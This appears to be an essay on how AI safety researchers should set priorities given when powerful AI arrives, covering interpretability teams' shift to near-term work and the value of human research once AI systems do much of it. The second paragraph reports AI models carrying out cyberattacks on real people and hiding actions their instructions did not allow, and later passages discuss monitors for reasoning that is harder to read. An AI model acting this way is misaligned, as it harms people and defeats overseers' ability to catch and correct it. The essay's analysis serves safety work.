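Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them down into parts that people can understand. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

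Lindsey gives reasons for this that don't depend on early AI. Models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions didn't allow, so Anthropic needs people who can investigate why. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can no longer catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes, they need tools that look inside it.

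The tools also affected the choice. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

These reasons don't depend on AI arriving in 2027, because the problems exist now and the tools would still be useful if it came in 2040. The change also happened over the past year, mostly before METR published its estimate. A preference for results within 18 months would suit someone who expects AI very soon, but the announcement doesn't show how much the team's forecasts contributed.

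Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that must be solved for AGI to go well, chosen partly to suit the team's particular strengths. Now that two leading teams have moved this way, fewer experienced people are probably working on the older aim of a full explanation, so an additional researcher could make more difference there.

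Some new evidence also suggests that the older aim is achievable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early examples of neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In one image model, people could at first easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons interpretable without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up for large language models, some of the work the teams set aside as too slow may be fast enough to help with early AI.

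### When AI does the safety research

The field can't recruit 13 times as many researchers in a year, but AI systems might do that much work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people will have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work by the end of 2027 and that AI systems add the equivalent of 20,000. Under the 1/x rule, one more year of human research is then worth a third of what it would have been without the AI systems' work.

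That makes human hours less valuable, but it isn't necessarily a reason to focus on late AI, because AI systems would also do research in that case. At 25% growth, people would have done about 75,000 researcher-years by the end of 2036, 7.5 times as much as by the end of 2027. If AI adds 20,000 researcher-years in each case, the ratio falls to about 3.2, and early AI becomes relatively less neglected. If a slower takeoff gives people years of help from AI they can control, and that help adds 300,000 researcher-years in the late case while the early case stays at 20,000, the ratio rises to 12.5. Taylor and MacAskill's view that later takeoffs will be slower makes the second result more plausible.

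Some human work becomes more valuable when AI does more of the research. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a test that makes the 20,000 AI researcher-years 1% more useful. She adds the equivalent of 200 researcher-years, compared with one from ordinary research. As in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, a contribution that raises everyone else's output by a percentage isn't diluted when that output grows. Nesov's argument for handing unfinished theories to AI relies on the same effect.

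But she has to finish the test before AI has done most of the research, so this work is urgent if automated research arrives in 2027. Persuading companies to use more of their AI labour for safety would also be urgent in that case. If a company planned to use 5% of that labour for safety and someone persuaded its leaders to use 6%, its AI safety research would rise by a fifth.

The value of AI labour depends on whether people can judge it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, AI will take over work such as finding software flaws long before it can choose a good research direction. Writing and running standard experiments may then quickly become less valuable work for a person to do, while the ability to tell a promising safety idea from a plausible mistake should become more valuable, because there will be far more ideas to judge.

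Trust is a harder problem, since Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If people can safely use only a tenth of what the AI produces, the 20,000 researcher-years shrink to 2,000, and a year of human research keeps more than 80% of its value. A monitor that let them use half instead of a tenth would add 8,000 researcher-years. The interpretability team's short-term work could therefore greatly affect how much help people get from AI later.

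Where a researcher works may also matter. While Anthropic holds back its newest models from general release, its staff may be able to use stronger systems for safety research than most outsiders can. If that lasts through 2027, a university researcher could guide AI research only by using older models or by publishing tests and research plans that the companies choose to use.
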